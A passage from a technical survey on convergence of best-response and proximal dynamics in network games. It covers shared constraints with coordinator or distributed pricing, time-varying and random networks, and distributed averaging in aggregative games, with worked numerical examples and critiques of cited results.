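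Unlike the damping discussed earlier, which leaves the equilibria unchanged, this form of memory moves the network equilibrium. Damping mixes the old action with the player's response after it is computed, whereas an own weight mixes the old action into the average before the player responds, which weakens the neighbours' influence relative to the private cost.

### Proximal responses

The cost f_i(y) + ½‖y − Σ_j P_ij x_j‖² covers many of the games above. Its minimiser is the proximal step of f_i applied to the neighbours' weighted average, which balances lowering f_i against staying close to that average. Grammatico calls the repetition of these steps proximal dynamics.

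If f_i only expresses a constraint, the proximal step is a projection. If f_i is ½θ_i(y − s_i)², the step is the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. The private cost f_i must be convex but may have kinks. For example, with f_i = 0.2|y − s_i|, a person starts from the neighbours' average and moves 0.2 towards their own view s_i, without going past it. If their view is 0.5, they move from an average of 0.9 to 0.7, and from an average of 0.6 to 0.5.

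Proximal steps never increase the distance between two points. When the points are single numbers and f is smooth, the step from z ends at the y that satisfies z = y + f′(y). Since f is convex, f′(y) never falls as y rises, so two averages z differ by at least as much as the responses y to them.

Grammatico proved that simultaneous proximal responses converge to a network equilibrium if the weight matrix satisfies a certain inequality. Every doubly stochastic matrix with positive own weights satisfies it. The inequality also implies a spectral norm of at most 1, so a row-stochastic matrix that is not doubly stochastic never satisfies it. Grammatico also simulated networks of 10 to 40 people with weight matrices that were not doubly stochastic. Opinions still settled, and network size made little difference to how quickly they did.

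Cenedese and colleagues later proved convergence for such networks if they are strongly connected and every player's own weight is positive. Their theorem does not cover networks with a leader who gives no weight to other players. Grammatico's theorem, by contrast, still holds when a doubly stochastic network splits into separate groups.

### Why positive own weights are enough

The proof measures distance by the total squared gap, weighted by the π_i introduced earlier. Averaging never increases this total, but that alone would still allow endless cycles, which the own weights rule out. The π_i form the network's left Perron-Frobenius eigenvector. If we scale them to sum to 1, π_i is the long-run share of time that a random walk along the links spends at player i.

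Let a be the smallest own weight. The weight matrix can then be written as

P = aI + (1 − a)B,

where B is another row-stochastic matrix with the same eigenvector. Averaging with P is therefore a damped version of averaging with B. The calculation that showed why damping stops cycles now shows that, for any list of gaps d,

‖Pd‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − (a/(1 − a))‖d − Pd‖²,

with all lengths weighted by π.

If everyone on the three-person line has an own weight of 0.1 and the rest is shared among their neighbours as before, the eigenvector is still (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). When two states differ only in the middle person's action, by 1, averaging turns the gaps (0, 1, 0) into (0.9, 0.1, 0.9). The ordinary squared length rises from 1 to 1.63, but the weighted one falls from 0.5 to 0.41, a drop of exactly the amount the formula guarantees, 0.09.

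Each player's proximal step uses only that player's own average, so it cannot increase any player's gap, whatever the weights. Combining both parts shows that, in every round, the weighted squared distance to any network equilibrium falls by at least *a* times the squared length of the players' move. This distance cannot fall below zero, so the moves shrink towards zero, and play converges.

Without own weights, followers on the line who start at (0, 0, 1) alternate forever. With own weights of 1/2, they move to (0, 1/4, 1/2), then to (1/8, 1/4, 3/8), and approach agreement at 1/4. This limit is the π-weighted average of their starting opinions.

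For doubly stochastic weights, Grammatico also states that the distance to equilibrium after k rounds is at most D²/(a(k + 1)), where D is the initial distance from the equilibrium that play approaches. However, the proof establishes this bound only for the squared length of the next move. For example, suppose two followers start at 0.4 and 0.6 with own weights of 0.9. After one round they are still 0.11 from agreement, which is ten times the stated bound. Play still converges, but small moves do not guarantee that an equilibrium is near.

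Cenedese and colleagues show that damped responses converge even when own weights are zero, and the limit is then a Nash equilibrium. Players with positive own weights can also reach a Nash equilibrium this way. Each first removes its own action from the average and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, which gives an average z̃_i of the others' actions. A Nash player's cost is then f_i(y) + ½(1 − P_ii)²‖y − z̃_i‖². Dividing by (1 − P_ii)² turns this into a proximal cost without own weights, so damped responses converge.

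### A limit that players share

So far, each player's constraint set has been independent of what the others do. Now suppose the players share a power line, and their total use must stay within its capacity. At a generalised network equilibrium, each player treats its average as fixed and plays the best action among those that satisfy the shared constraint given the others' actions. If own weights are zero, this is a generalised Nash equilibrium, as Cenedese, Belgioioso and colleagues point out in *Time-varying constrained proximal type dynamics in multi-agent network games* (2019).

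The paper's example of non-convergence has two players and the constraint x_1 + x_2 = 0. Each player's only permitted response is the negative of the other's action. If they start at (1, 1) and move simultaneously, both switch to −1, then back to 1, and so on. They never satisfy the constraint because each corrects the whole error. If they took turns, the first move would satisfy it and play would end.

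A capacity limit can have the same effect. Suppose each of two firms chooses its use y to minimise ½(y − x_j)² + ½(y − s_i)², where x_j is the other firm's use and the targets are s = (1, 2). Their total use must not exceed 2. Without this limit, they would settle at (4/3, 5/3). With the limit, each firm's best response is the smaller of (x_j + s_i)/2 and the capacity the other leaves free. If both start at zero and respond simultaneously, they soon alternate between (1, 1.25), which exceeds the limit, and (0.75, 1), which leaves capacity unused.

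The game also has many equilibria. Any split of the capacity in which firm 1 uses between 2/3 and 1 is a generalised Nash equilibrium, because neither firm wants to use less and neither has room to use more. If the firms take turns, the equilibrium they reach depends on the starting point and on who moves first.

Prices offer a way to choose among these equilibria. If each firm pays 1/2 per unit of use, they choose 5/6 and 7/6, which exactly fills the line. At an even split of (1, 1), firm 1 would stay at a price of zero, but firm 2 would stay only at a price of 1. Li, Pavel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Discrete-Time Primal-Dual Algorithm for Distributed GNE Seeking*, look for the variational equilibrium, where everyone faces the same price. Economists interpret this as the absence of price discrimination.

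### Prices set by a coordinator

The algorithm of Cenedese and colleagues, called Prox-GNWE, uses a coordinator who knows the total use and broadcasts a price. It covers linear shared constraints, and each iteration has three steps:

1. Each player finds a trial action that minimises its proximal cost, plus what it pays, plus a penalty for moving far from its current action.
2. The coordinator computes a trial price, which is higher than the current price if total use exceeds the limit and lower, but never below zero, if there is spare capacity.
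3. The players exchange their trial actions. They and the coordinator then correct their moves for the effect of the trial actions and the trial price.

The correction matters because a price that only follows excess demand can overshoot. Suppose the two players who must satisfy x_1 + x_2 = 0 have no private costs and pay a price that rises when their sum is positive and falls when it is negative. By the time a positive sum falls to zero, the price is high and pushes the sum below zero. Starting from (1, 1) with a step size of 1/2, the combined error in the sum and the price grows by 22% per round. Grammatico's earlier algorithm, which also uses an extra agent to set the price, takes a trial step and then recalculates the step from the values at the trial point. With the same step size, it shrinks the error by 13% per round.

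Uncorrected prices can still work well when players have private costs. Grammatico simulated a standard test model of the New England power grid after a 20% cut at the largest generator and a 20% rise in the largest load. The uncorrected updates converged fastest, although no theorem guaranteed convergence.

Grammatico's theorem for the corrected algorithm places no condition on the network, but one step of the proof requires every eigenvalue of P + P′ to be at most 2. This condition fails on the three-person line, where the largest eigenvalue is 2.12. Cenedese and colleagues solve this problem by using the eigenvector-weighted distance, which requires each player to multiply the broadcast price by its own eigenvector weight.

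These shares affect how much each player cuts its use. Suppose three players on the line have targets (1, 1, 2) and the same cost as the two firms, except that each reacts to its neighbours' average. Without a limit, their total use is 3.83. If the limit is 3, a common price of 0.28 reduces each player's use by 0.28. With shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the middle player pays 0.38 per unit and the end players pay 0.19. The middle player then cuts its use by 0.32 and the end players cut theirs by 0.26 each. The better-connected player pays more for capacity only to secure convergence. With doubly stochastic weights, all shares are equal and everyone pays the same price.

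Cenedese and colleagues prove that Prox-GNWE converges to a generalised network equilibrium from any starting point. Their further claim that every such equilibrium corresponds to a broadcast price with the given shares is false, because only one of the many equilibria in the two-firm example has equal prices.

The players satisfy the shared constraint only in the limit. Cenedese and colleagues tested the algorithm on five agents who jointly fitted a model to 500 noisy measurements, under the constraint that their estimates agree. The estimates differed during the run, and agreement took longer when the data were noisier. If the shared constraint were that a power line must never be overloaded, the players would need to finish the calculation before acting on the result.

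### Without a coordinator

More recent algorithms replace the coordinator with communication between neighbours. In the algorithm that Li and colleagues study, each player keeps its own copy of the price and knows only its own contribution to the constraint. The player raises its copy when its contribution exceeds its part of the limit, and also moves the copy towards its neighbours' copies. A second variable accumulates past differences between the copies, so that they eventually agree.

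If each of the two firms is allotted half of the capacity, or 1 unit, then at the equal-price equilibrium firm 1 uses 1/6 of a unit less than its half and firm 2 uses 1/6 more. Without the second variable, their copies of the price would therefore drift apart. The second variable settles at values that differ by 1/6, which cancels the drift. This difference in effect represents a transfer of spare capacity from firm 1 to firm 2.

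Players in this algorithm take small gradient steps instead of best responding. Li and colleagues prove that it converges from any starting point if the constraints are linear and the fixed step size is small enough. The algorithm does not need the correction step, but marginal costs must be strongly monotone. The two firms meet this condition, but the players with no private costs do not.

Convergence is harder to guarantee when constraints are nonlinear. Li and colleagues give an example with the constraint x_1² + x_2² ≤ 2 in which, for any fixed step, play diverges if the initial price is high enough. The price multiplies the constraint's slope, which grows with the actions, so each correction overshoots by more than the last. They prove convergence from any bounded set of starting points, but the permitted step may depend on that set.

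Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad (2026), in *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, use a penalty instead of prices. The penalty is zero exactly when the players satisfy the shared constraints, and the method looks for the equilibrium among the actions with zero penalty. Each player projects only onto its own constraint set and updates its estimates of everyone's actions by communicating with neighbours. The method handles nonlinear constraints with a fixed step size, and its error bound after t iterations is proportional to 1/t. It also requires strongly monotone marginal costs, as well as bounded action sets and a condition that holds, for example, when some permitted combination of actions strictly satisfies every shared constraint.

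Of these methods, the algorithms in Bianchi's *Equilibrium seeking in games under partial-decision information* (2023) are the closest to best-response play. In each round, players minimise their costs instead of taking a gradient step, and they estimate the actions they cannot observe. Bianchi reports that the algorithms need less communication than earlier gradient methods and, more surprisingly, less computation.

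Other work obtains faster convergence for narrower classes of constraints. Bianchi, Benenati and Grammatico (2023), in *Linear convergence in time-varying generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, study shared equality constraints, such as supply matching demand. If no constraint is redundant, the error of their method shrinks by at least a fixed factor per iteration. They also give a version of the method without a coordinator for games in which players react to an aggregate.

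To work without a coordinator, the methods of Li and colleagues and of Tatarenko and colleagues both assume that communication links run in both directions, whereas Prox-GNWE also works when players listen to others who do not listen to them.

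## When the links change during play

People gain and lose friends while their opinions are still changing, and online sellers face different customers every day. When the weight matrix changes between rounds, the equilibrium usually changes too. If players respond fully, or damp their responses by a fixed fraction, play can settle only at a point that is an equilibrium for every network that keeps occurring, and often no such point exists. This problem does not arise when the changing links only carry information about a fixed game, as in the next section.

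### Two networks in turn

Take the three people with private views (0, 0, 1) and stubbornness θ = 1, and let the network alternate between the line and the network where everyone is linked. In each round, all three respond simultaneously to the current network. Wherever they start, play converges to a two-step cycle.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the line | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.583 |
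| Play after each round on the line | 0.083 | 0.190 | 0.583 |
| Equilibrium when everyone is linked | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Play after each round with everyone linked | 0.193 | 0.167 | 0.568 |

The cycle is the same for every starting point because each response halves the largest gap between two runs, whichever network is in use. Neither step of the cycle is an equilibrium of either network. The cycle also goes outside the range between the two equilibria. The person on the right drops to 0.568, below their equilibrium opinions of 0.583 on one network and 0.600 on the other, because the left person starts the fully linked round with the low opinion they held on the line.

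If each network lasts for many rounds, play comes close to each network's equilibrium in turn. *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (Proskurnikov, Tempo and colleagues, 2017) describes this oscillation for opinion games in general.

### One equilibrium for all the networks

A persistent network equilibrium is a set of actions that is a network equilibrium for every network that occurs from some round on. It need not be an equilibrium for networks that appear only before that round.

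In the opinion game without binding limits, different neighbour aggregates always produce different responses. A persistent equilibrium therefore requires each person's aggregate to stay the same when the network changes. In the example, the left person's aggregate is x_2 on the line and the average of x_2 and x_3 when everyone is linked, so x_2 must equal x_3. The same argument for the right person gives x_1 = x_2. So all three must hold the same opinion, which happens in equilibrium among stubborn people only if they have the same private view.

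Even a modest change in weights can rule out a persistent equilibrium. Cenedese and colleagues give an example with two players whose private targets are 1 and 2. When both players weigh the two actions equally, the equilibrium is (1.25, 1.75). When both give player 2's action a weight of 2/3, it is (1.33, 1.83). If the weights switch between these two settings every round, play ends up alternating between (1.28, 1.78) and (1.31, 1.81), which are a third as far apart as the two equilibria.

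Players who disagree can still have a persistent equilibrium if limits on their actions prevent them from moving closer together. Suppose player 1 must choose an action between 0 and 0.2, player 2 must choose one between 0.8 and 1, and each wants only to be near its average. Then (0.2, 0.8) is a network equilibrium for every choice of weights, because each player is already as close to the other as its limits allow.

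### Why convergence on each network is not enough

Play can fail to settle even when a persistent equilibrium exists and each network alone would lead to it. Proskurnikov and colleagues give an example with a leader who never moves and two followers with no stubbornness. On the first network, follower A copies the leader and follower B copies A. On the second, A copies B and B copies the leader. Under either network alone, both followers reach the leader's opinion within two rounds.

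Suppose the networks alternate, the leader stays at 0, and follower A starts at 1. In the first round, B copies A's 1 while A moves to 0. In the second, A copies the 1 back from B while B moves to 0. The followers pass the 1 back and forth forever, so they never both agree with the leader. If each follower kept a weight of 1/2 on its own last opinion, the disagreement would shrink by about a third every two rounds.

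The convergence proofs for a fixed row-stochastic network use a distance that weights each player's squared gap by π_i, the player's random-walk share. These weights depend on the network, so a round that reduces the distance for one network may increase it for another. Simply combining the proofs for the individual networks is therefore not enough to show convergence when the links change.

### Guarantees when a persistent equilibrium exists

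Doubly stochastic networks avoid this difficulty because all players have equal shares in each one. Grammatico proves that plain simultaneous responses converge under any sequence of such networks if a persistent equilibrium exists and own weights stay above a fixed positive number. Without own weights, damping the responses by a fixed fraction is enough.

Play can converge without reaching an equilibrium if influence fades too quickly. Suppose two followers start at 0 and 1, give each other weights of 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on, and put the remaining weight on themselves. Their disagreement shrinks by a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth, and so on, so their actions converge to 1/4 and 3/4, although only agreement is a persistent equilibrium here. Grammatico excludes such cases by requiring the networks to come arbitrarily close, again and again, to one whose equilibria are all persistent.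 Such cases also cannot occur when the networks come from a finite set, because some networks must then keep recurring with the same weights.

Grammatico also states the same 1/(k + 1) bound on the distance after k rounds as for a fixed network. But no bound that depends only on the number of rounds can hold under arbitrary switching, because the network can have no links between players for a million rounds before it switches to one that brings them together. The followers make no progress in the meantime.

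For networks that are only row-stochastic, Cenedese and colleagues change what players respond to. Instead of its average σ_i, player i uses

(1 − q_i)x_i + q_i σ_i,

where q_i is proportional to the player's share π_i on the current network. This turns the weight matrix into a doubly stochastic one. Its rows still sum to 1, and the sum of column j now differs from 1 by Σ_i q_i P_ij − q_j, which is zero by the definition of the shares.

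On the three-person line with own weights of 1/2, for example, each end person gives the middle person a weight of 1/2, while the middle person gives each end person 1/4. The shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If each q_i equals person i's share, everyone gives each neighbour a weight of 1/8. The weights are then equal in both directions along every link, so the ordinary distance works for all the modified networks.

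The update in the 2019 version of the paper needs a correction because it reduces the neighbours' influence on each player but leaves the player's private cost unchanged, which gives the private cost too much weight. For example, the two players with private targets 0 and 1 and own weights of 1/2 have a network equilibrium of (1/4, 3/4). With the paper's scaling of q, the update leads them to (0.21, 0.79), even if the network never changes. Multiplying each private cost by q_i restores the right equilibrium, and the convergence argument still works. Players who have constraints but no private costs don't need the correction.

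Players generally cannot work out their q_i from their own links. If the two ends of the line become linked, all three shares become 1/3, so the middle player must lower their q_i even though their own links haven't changed. Cenedese and colleagues therefore suggest the method mainly for a known, finite set of networks, whose shares can be calculated in advance. One exception is when the weights are symmetric, which makes all shares equal. Another is when links run both ways and players split their attention equally, which makes each share proportional to the player's number of neighbours.

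*Towards time-varying proximal dynamics in Multi-Agent Network Games* proves convergence when each network lasts long enough before the next replaces it. Each network has its own weighted measure of the players' distance from equilibrium, and switching measures can increase the measured distance. If the network lasts long enough, the distance falls by more than the switch can add. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many networks, that they all recur forever, and that the players' next move is never tiny compared with their distance from equilibrium. The required duration grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest player weights in each measure.

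### A distance that works for every network

For a finite set of strongly connected networks in which each player gives positive weight to its own action, plain proximal responses converge to a persistent equilibrium whenever one exists, without the modified update or a waiting time. The proof measures distance by the largest gap between any player's action and that player's action at a persistent equilibrium. Neither averaging nor a proximal response can increase this distance, whatever the weights.

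A player with the largest gap can keep it only if everyone that player listens to, itself included, has the same gap in the same direction. On a strongly connected network, at least one player with the largest gap listens to someone with a different gap, unless all players are off by the same amount. The group with the largest gap therefore loses members every round until the largest gap falls. If all players are off by the same amount and nobody's gap shrinks, they are already at another persistent equilibrium. In the example with a leader, the followers put no weight on themselves, so the largest gap can pass from one to the other without shrinking.

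*A Distributed Algorithm for Computing a Common Fixed Point* (2016) proves a related result for players who share a fixed point, an action that every player would keep if its average equalled that action. Each player takes an equal-weight average of its current neighbours' actions and then applies its own map, which moves every point that is not fixed strictly closer to all of the map's fixed points. If the network is strongly connected in every round, all players converge to the same shared fixed point. The 2017 version requires only that the links combined over repeated stretches of time connect everyone. It gives no convergence rates, because such maps can approach their fixed points arbitrarily slowly.

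### Constraints that change too

Cenedese and colleagues extend their coordinator-based method to games in which the network and the shared linear constraints change from round to round. Each player now multiplies the broadcast price by its share on the current network. Play converges if, from some round on, the same set of actions and the same price are an equilibrium in every round.

Assuming that a persistent equilibrium exists is a much stronger assumption when the constraints change. Without a limit, the two firms that share a power line use 3 units in total. If capacity varies between 3 and 4 units, they can stay at that equilibrium with a price of zero. If it varies between 2 and 3, no persistent equilibrium exists. At a price of zero, the firms want 3 units, which is too much when capacity is 2. A positive price requires them to fill the line exactly in every round, which fixed actions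 cannot do when capacity changes.

The simulation in the paper avoids this conflict. Fifteen players each chose an action with five components, on small-world networks that were redrawn during play. They had to keep the differences between their actions within a limit that tightened over time. Play converged to full agreement, which satisfies the limit however tight it gets.

### How restrictive is the existence assumption?

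All these guarantees of convergence to a persistent equilibrium assume that one exists. Grammatico writes that its existence is "unclear in general", and Cenedese and colleagues call existence one of the most important open questions for these games. They defend the assumption by arguing that play cannot converge without it. This is correct for full responses and a finite set of recurring networks, because if play converges, continuity makes the limit an equilibrium of each recurring network. But the theorems don't apply when there is no persistent equilibrium, and in opinion games with private views there usually isn't one. If someone in such a game shifts attention between two friends with different opinions, the average they react to changes unless other shifts cancel the effect exactly.

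The assumption is easiest to justify when players can agree. If no player is stubborn, agreement at any value is an equilibrium of every network. Proskurnikov and colleagues consider a fixed network in which every player is either stubborn or influenced, directly or through others, by someone who is. They prove that final opinions agree if and only if all the stubborn players have the same private view, which includes the case of a single stubborn player. Agreement at that view remains an equilibrium when the links change.

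Some engineering problems have the same structure. Engineers can design robots that must choose a common meeting point, or computers that fit one model to separate data, so that a shared solution exists. Cenedese and colleagues note that this condition is easier to check than the existence of a persistent equilibrium, since it depends only on the players' own costs and constraints. The condition is also stronger, because the two players confined to separate intervals have a persistent equilibrium but no action in common.

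### Following a moving equilibrium

When no persistent equilibrium exists, we can instead ask how closely play follows the current one. Suppose every response shrinks the largest gap by a factor r below 1, and no player's equilibrium action changes by more than d from one round to the next. If a player's distance from the previous equilibrium was at most e, its distance from the new one is at most e + d, and the response reduces this to r(e + d). In the long run, the distance is therefore at most

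rd/(1 − r).

In the opinion game, r = 1/(1 + θ), so the limit is d/θ. In the alternating example, the left person's equilibrium opinion changes most, by 0.117, so for θ = 1 the limit is also 0.117. Once play has reached the cycle, the actual distance after a round is at most 0.033. It is smaller because part of each change reverses the previous one, while the limit allows for changes that always push in the worst direction.

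When people are less stubborn, they follow the equilibrium less closely, and the equilibrium itself may also move further. If a change in links alters each person's aggregate by at most a at the old equilibrium, then d is at most a/θ, as shown earlier, and the long-run distance is at most a/θ². At θ = 0.1, this bound is a hundred times the bound on the direct effect of the change.

Proskurnikov and colleagues give a condition under which the effect of the starting point fades even when some people have no stubbornness. It applies to a window of s + 1 rounds. In the first round, a person gets a mark if they give their private view a share of at least δ in their response. Each later round starts with no marks, and a person gets one if they meet that test in that round or give a weight of at least ε to someone marked in the round before. If everyone has a mark in the last round, the window multiplies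 the largest gap between two runs by at most 1 − δεˢ. With s = 2 and δ = ε = 1/2, this factor is at most 7/8.

If such windows keep occurring, initial opinions lose all influence and everyone's opinion ends up within the range of the private views, though opinions may keep moving within that range. In the example with a leader and two followers, the marks never cover both followers in the same round, so the condition correctly fails.

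The tracking error shrinks to zero if the equilibrium moves less and less each round. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024) studies players who observe only the costs they incur, in games whose cost functions change over time. It covers games that converge to a fixed game, and games in which the equilibrium's total movement over T rounds grows more slowly than T. In the first case, it gives a convergence rate for the actions themselves rather than their average over time. Alternating networks fit neither case, since the equilibrium moves by the same amount every round.

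According to *Learning in Time-Varying Monotone Network Games with Dynamic Populations* (Al Taha, Rokade and Parise, 2024), work on equilibria whose movement doesn't slow down aims for a weaker result. Such work bounds the players' total regret by an amount that grows at the same rate as the movement of the equilibrium.

### Links that fail at random

If chance decides which links are active, opinions may have a stable average that no single round resembles. Suppose a coin toss before each round decides whether our three people use the line or the fully linked network. Their opinions never settle. But because each toss is independent of earlier play, their expected opinions follow best-response play on the average of the two networks and converge to its equilibrium, (0.141, 0.182, 0.586).

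*Gossips and Prejudices* (2013) studies a randomised version of the opinion game. According to Proskurnikov and colleagues, opinions in this version converge on average under the same condition that guarantees convergence on a fixed network.

Actions themselves can settle if players take shrinking steps towards their best responses. Each later step has little effect, and the random differences between rounds average out. Our three people would then approach (0.141, 0.182, 0.586). This point is not an equilibrium of either network, but with the cost function from the opinion game, no one could gain more than about 0.005 in any round by deviating.

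Al Taha, Rokade and Parise (2023), in *Gradient Dynamics in Linear Quadratic Network Games with Time-Varying Connectivity*, prove a general convergence result for quadratic costs. Each player reacts to the weighted sum of the others' actions divided by N, and each round draws every link weight independently from a fixed distribution between 0 and 1. Players take a step down the slope of their current cost rather than best responding. The step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Play then converges with probability 1 to the equilibrium of the expected network. Only the expected network, not each round's network, has to meet the spectral-norm condition for uniqueness.

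One application is an online market where sellers set prices and new customers arrive each day, who differ in which products they like to buy together. A seller can calculate its step from its own price, the number of customers and its sales on the previous day, without knowing which other products those customers considered.

The 2023 paper also covers the case where each player takes part in a round with its own fixed probability. An absent player neither moves nor affects anyone. The 2024 paper extends the results from quadratic costs to other smooth costs. Its theorem requires bounded costs and slopes, convex and bounded action sets, and strongly monotone expected marginal costs. Play then converges to the Nash equilibrium of the game in which everyone minimises their expected cost. Unless costs are quadratic, this equilibrium may differ from that of the expected network, because the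 expected cost depends on how much the aggregate varies as well as on its mean.

With steps of 1/(μpk) in round k, where μ is the strong monotonicity constant and p is the lowest participation probability, the expected distance from equilibrium is at most √(ND/k). D does not depend on k. Reducing this bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds, and a larger population needs more rounds for the same total distance. Al Taha and colleagues also prove that, with slightly larger steps, the distance within a single run shrinks almost as fast as 1/√k.

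The equilibrium that players learn is close to an equilibrium of each round's game if the population is large. For quadratic costs, a fixed population and actions that are single numbers no larger than 1 in size, the 2023 paper shows that in any given round it is an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε = 2|α|√(ln(2N/δ)/(2N))

and α is the strength of the network effect. With α = 1 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.41 for 100 players and 0.05 for 10,000. For a population of fixed size, more rounds don't reduce this error, because each new network still differs from the expected one.

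The guarantee relies on averaging over many independent links, which limits where it applies. If each person has about 20 friends however large the population is, dividing the sum by N makes the friends' influence vanish as N grows, so the small error is little evidence of accuracy in a network where that influence matters. The guarantee also assumes that links are independent between rounds, which excludes lasting friendships. In most social networks, whether a link is active today makes a large difference to whether it is active tomorrow.

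## Reaching the population average through neighbours

Links have so far decided whose actions a player reacts to. In many games everyone reacts to the same quantity, and links only determine who can tell whom about it. A firm's price depends on the output of all its rivals, including those it never talks to, and a building's electricity price depends on everybody's demand. In an average aggregative game, each player's cost depends on its own action and on the population average

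σ̄ = (x_1 + … + x_N)/N.

If nobody announces σ̄, players have to work it out by talking to their neighbours.

An interaction link from one player to another means that the second player's action enters the first player's cost. An information link means only that the first player can hear from the second. In an average aggregative game, every player has an interaction link to every other player, while the information links may form a sparse network. The costs and constraints alone determine the equilibrium, so changing the information links, even during play, does not change it. The information network does affect how fast players reach the equilibrium.

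Suppose the three people with private views s = (0, 0, 1) now each want to be close to σ̄, the average action of all three. Person i has the cost ½(x_i − σ̄)² + ½(x_i − s_i)². If they treat the average as fixed, each moves to the midpoint between σ̄ and s_i. The average then settles at 1/3 and the actions at (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), whether the three sit in a line, a ring or a triangle.

In a general game, a player whose costs depend on players it cannot hear from may have to estimate every other player's action. Bianchi designed a framework in which players estimate only what they need. In an average aggregative game, each player needs only one estimate, however many players there are.

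### Averaging several times before each response

The first method comes from Parise and colleagues. Between two responses, the players hold ν of the communication rounds introduced earlier, in which they repeatedly average with the weight matrix P. Player i then has the estimate

Σ_j (P^ν)_ij x_j,

where P^ν is P multiplied by itself ν times. The players then respond as if they were playing a network game with the weights P^ν. If all entries of P^ν approach 1/N as ν grows, every estimate approaches the population average.

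This doesn't happen on the three-person line with its original weights, where P^ν alternates just as followers' opinions do. After an odd number of rounds, the person at each end knows only the middle person's action, and after an even number, the middle person knows only their own action.

Everyone's estimate approaches the population average if and only if P is primitive and doubly stochastic. P is primitive if some power of it has only positive entries, so that after enough rounds everyone's action counts in everyone's estimate. This makes all the estimates approach a common weighted average, and double stochasticity makes the weights in that average equal. On the line, own weights of 1/2 make P primitive, but, as shown earlier, the middle person then counts twice as much as the person at either end.

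When links only carry information, players can choose weights that lead them to the population average, whereas changing the weights on interaction links would change the game. Any two linked players can give each other a weight of 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of their numbers of neighbours, and each player keeps the remaining weight. On the line, this gives the rows (2/3, 1/3, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/3, 2/3). The matrix is symmetric, hence doubly stochastic, and its square has only positive entries.

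The table shows where responses settle on the line with these new weights.

| Rounds before each response | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.167 | 0.792 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.167 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.149 | 0.167 | 0.684 |
| 10 | 0.164 | 0.167 | 0.669 |
| Exact average | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |

The middle person hears from both ends and knows the exact average after one round. With few rounds, the people at the ends give their own actions too much weight in their estimates, so they stay too close to their private views.

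### How large is the remaining error?

Parise and colleagues prove that the point where responses settle is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the average game, with

ε = K(1/N + ‖P^ν − J‖).

J is the matrix whose entries are all 1/N, and the norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The constant K does not depend on N, P or ν, as long as the action sets and the numbers q_i in the quadratic cost stay within fixed bounds as the population grows.

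The first term arises because each player treats σ̄ as fixed, although its own action makes up 1/N of it. This term remains even if everyone knows the average exactly, as when a central coordinator broadcasts it. In the three-person example, the person on the right could lower their cost by 0.004 by moving from 0.667 to 0.744. The second term is the estimation error, which more communication removes.

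For a symmetric network, let μ be the size of the largest eigenvalue of P in absolute value, leaving out the eigenvalue 1. The error is then of order

1/N + √N μ^ν.

With μ = 0.8, bringing the second term down to 0.01 takes 31 rounds for 100 players and 42 rounds for 10,000. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the population, as long as μ stays below a fixed number less than 1.

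That last condition excludes many sparse networks, including growing rings. In a ring of 100 players who each give themselves a weight of 1/2 and their two neighbours 1/4 each, μ is 0.999, and the same accuracy takes about 7,000 rounds. Families of expander graphs do meet the condition. In these graphs, each player has the same small number of links, but no large group is nearly cut off from the rest.

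The bound on ε is also loose because a player's possible gain falls with the square of the error in its estimate. If the player's cost has curvature m in its own action and the error shifts its marginal cost by e, the player can gain at most e²/(2m) by correcting its action. For exact averages and a large population, the possible gain shrinks like 1/N² instead of 1/N.

### Electricity demand without a coordinator

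Parise and colleagues tested the method on their electricity game, in which buildings schedule their power use over 24 hours. Each building had a randomly drawn plan and could shift its use between hours, but it had to keep the day's total unchanged and could use power only within a randomly drawn window.

Five companies managed the buildings. In each communication round, each manager averaged the demand of its own buildings, exchanged the result with the managers next to it on a ring, and passed the new value back to its buildings. The simulations compared ν = 2, 10 and 50 against a central coordinator, using ten random populations of each size, up to about 200 buildings. All schemes used updates with memory and shrinking steps.

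The number of iterations hardly depended on the number of buildings. More communication rounds reduced both the number of iterations and how much a building could gain by deviating. Even with few rounds (small ν), the results were similar to those obtained with a coordinator.

The size of the ring helps to explain this. If each manager gives both neighbours a weight of 1/2, μ is 0.81, and the factor μ^ν is 0.65 after 2 rounds, 0.12 after 10 and 0.00003 after 50. Each manager averages its own buildings exactly, so the estimation error depends only on the five managers, and adding buildings doesn't change these numbers. The simulation is good evidence that this kind of hierarchy can grow, but it doesn't test a large population of buildings that communicate only with each other.

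Raising ν from 2 to 50 also increases total communication, even if fewer iterations are needed. Each iteration takes 25 times as many messages, while the number of iterations can have fallen at most about fourfold, since all the counts lay between about 20 and 80.

Parise and colleagues use an earlier scheme for heating and cooling systems as a comparison. It finds an exact equilibrium, but it needs a coordinator and a condition that becomes stricter as the population grows. The condition is ρ ≥ λ(N − 3)/2, where N is the number of buildings and, as before, λ is the price's sensitivity to average demand and ρ is the penalty for departing from the plan. For 103 buildings, ρ must be at least 50λ. With repeated averaging, the condition given earlier for plain best responses, ρ > λ/2, still applies and does not depend on the population size.

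### When the average must stay below a limit

*A distributed algorithm for almost-Nash equilibria of average aggregative games* (Parise, Gentile and Lygeros, 2020) extends repeated averaging to players who share a linear constraint on the average, such as the capacity of a grid. Each player keeps its own copy of a price for the constraint. In every iteration, the players average these copies over ν rounds, take a gradient step that includes the price, average their new actions over another ν rounds, and adjust their prices.

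The actions the players settle on satisfy the true constraint exactly, even though each player's estimate of total use is slightly wrong. At these actions, every player's estimate of the average is within the constraint's limit, so the mean of the estimates is too. This mean equals the true average because the weights are doubly stochastic, which gives each action a total weight of 1 across all the estimates.

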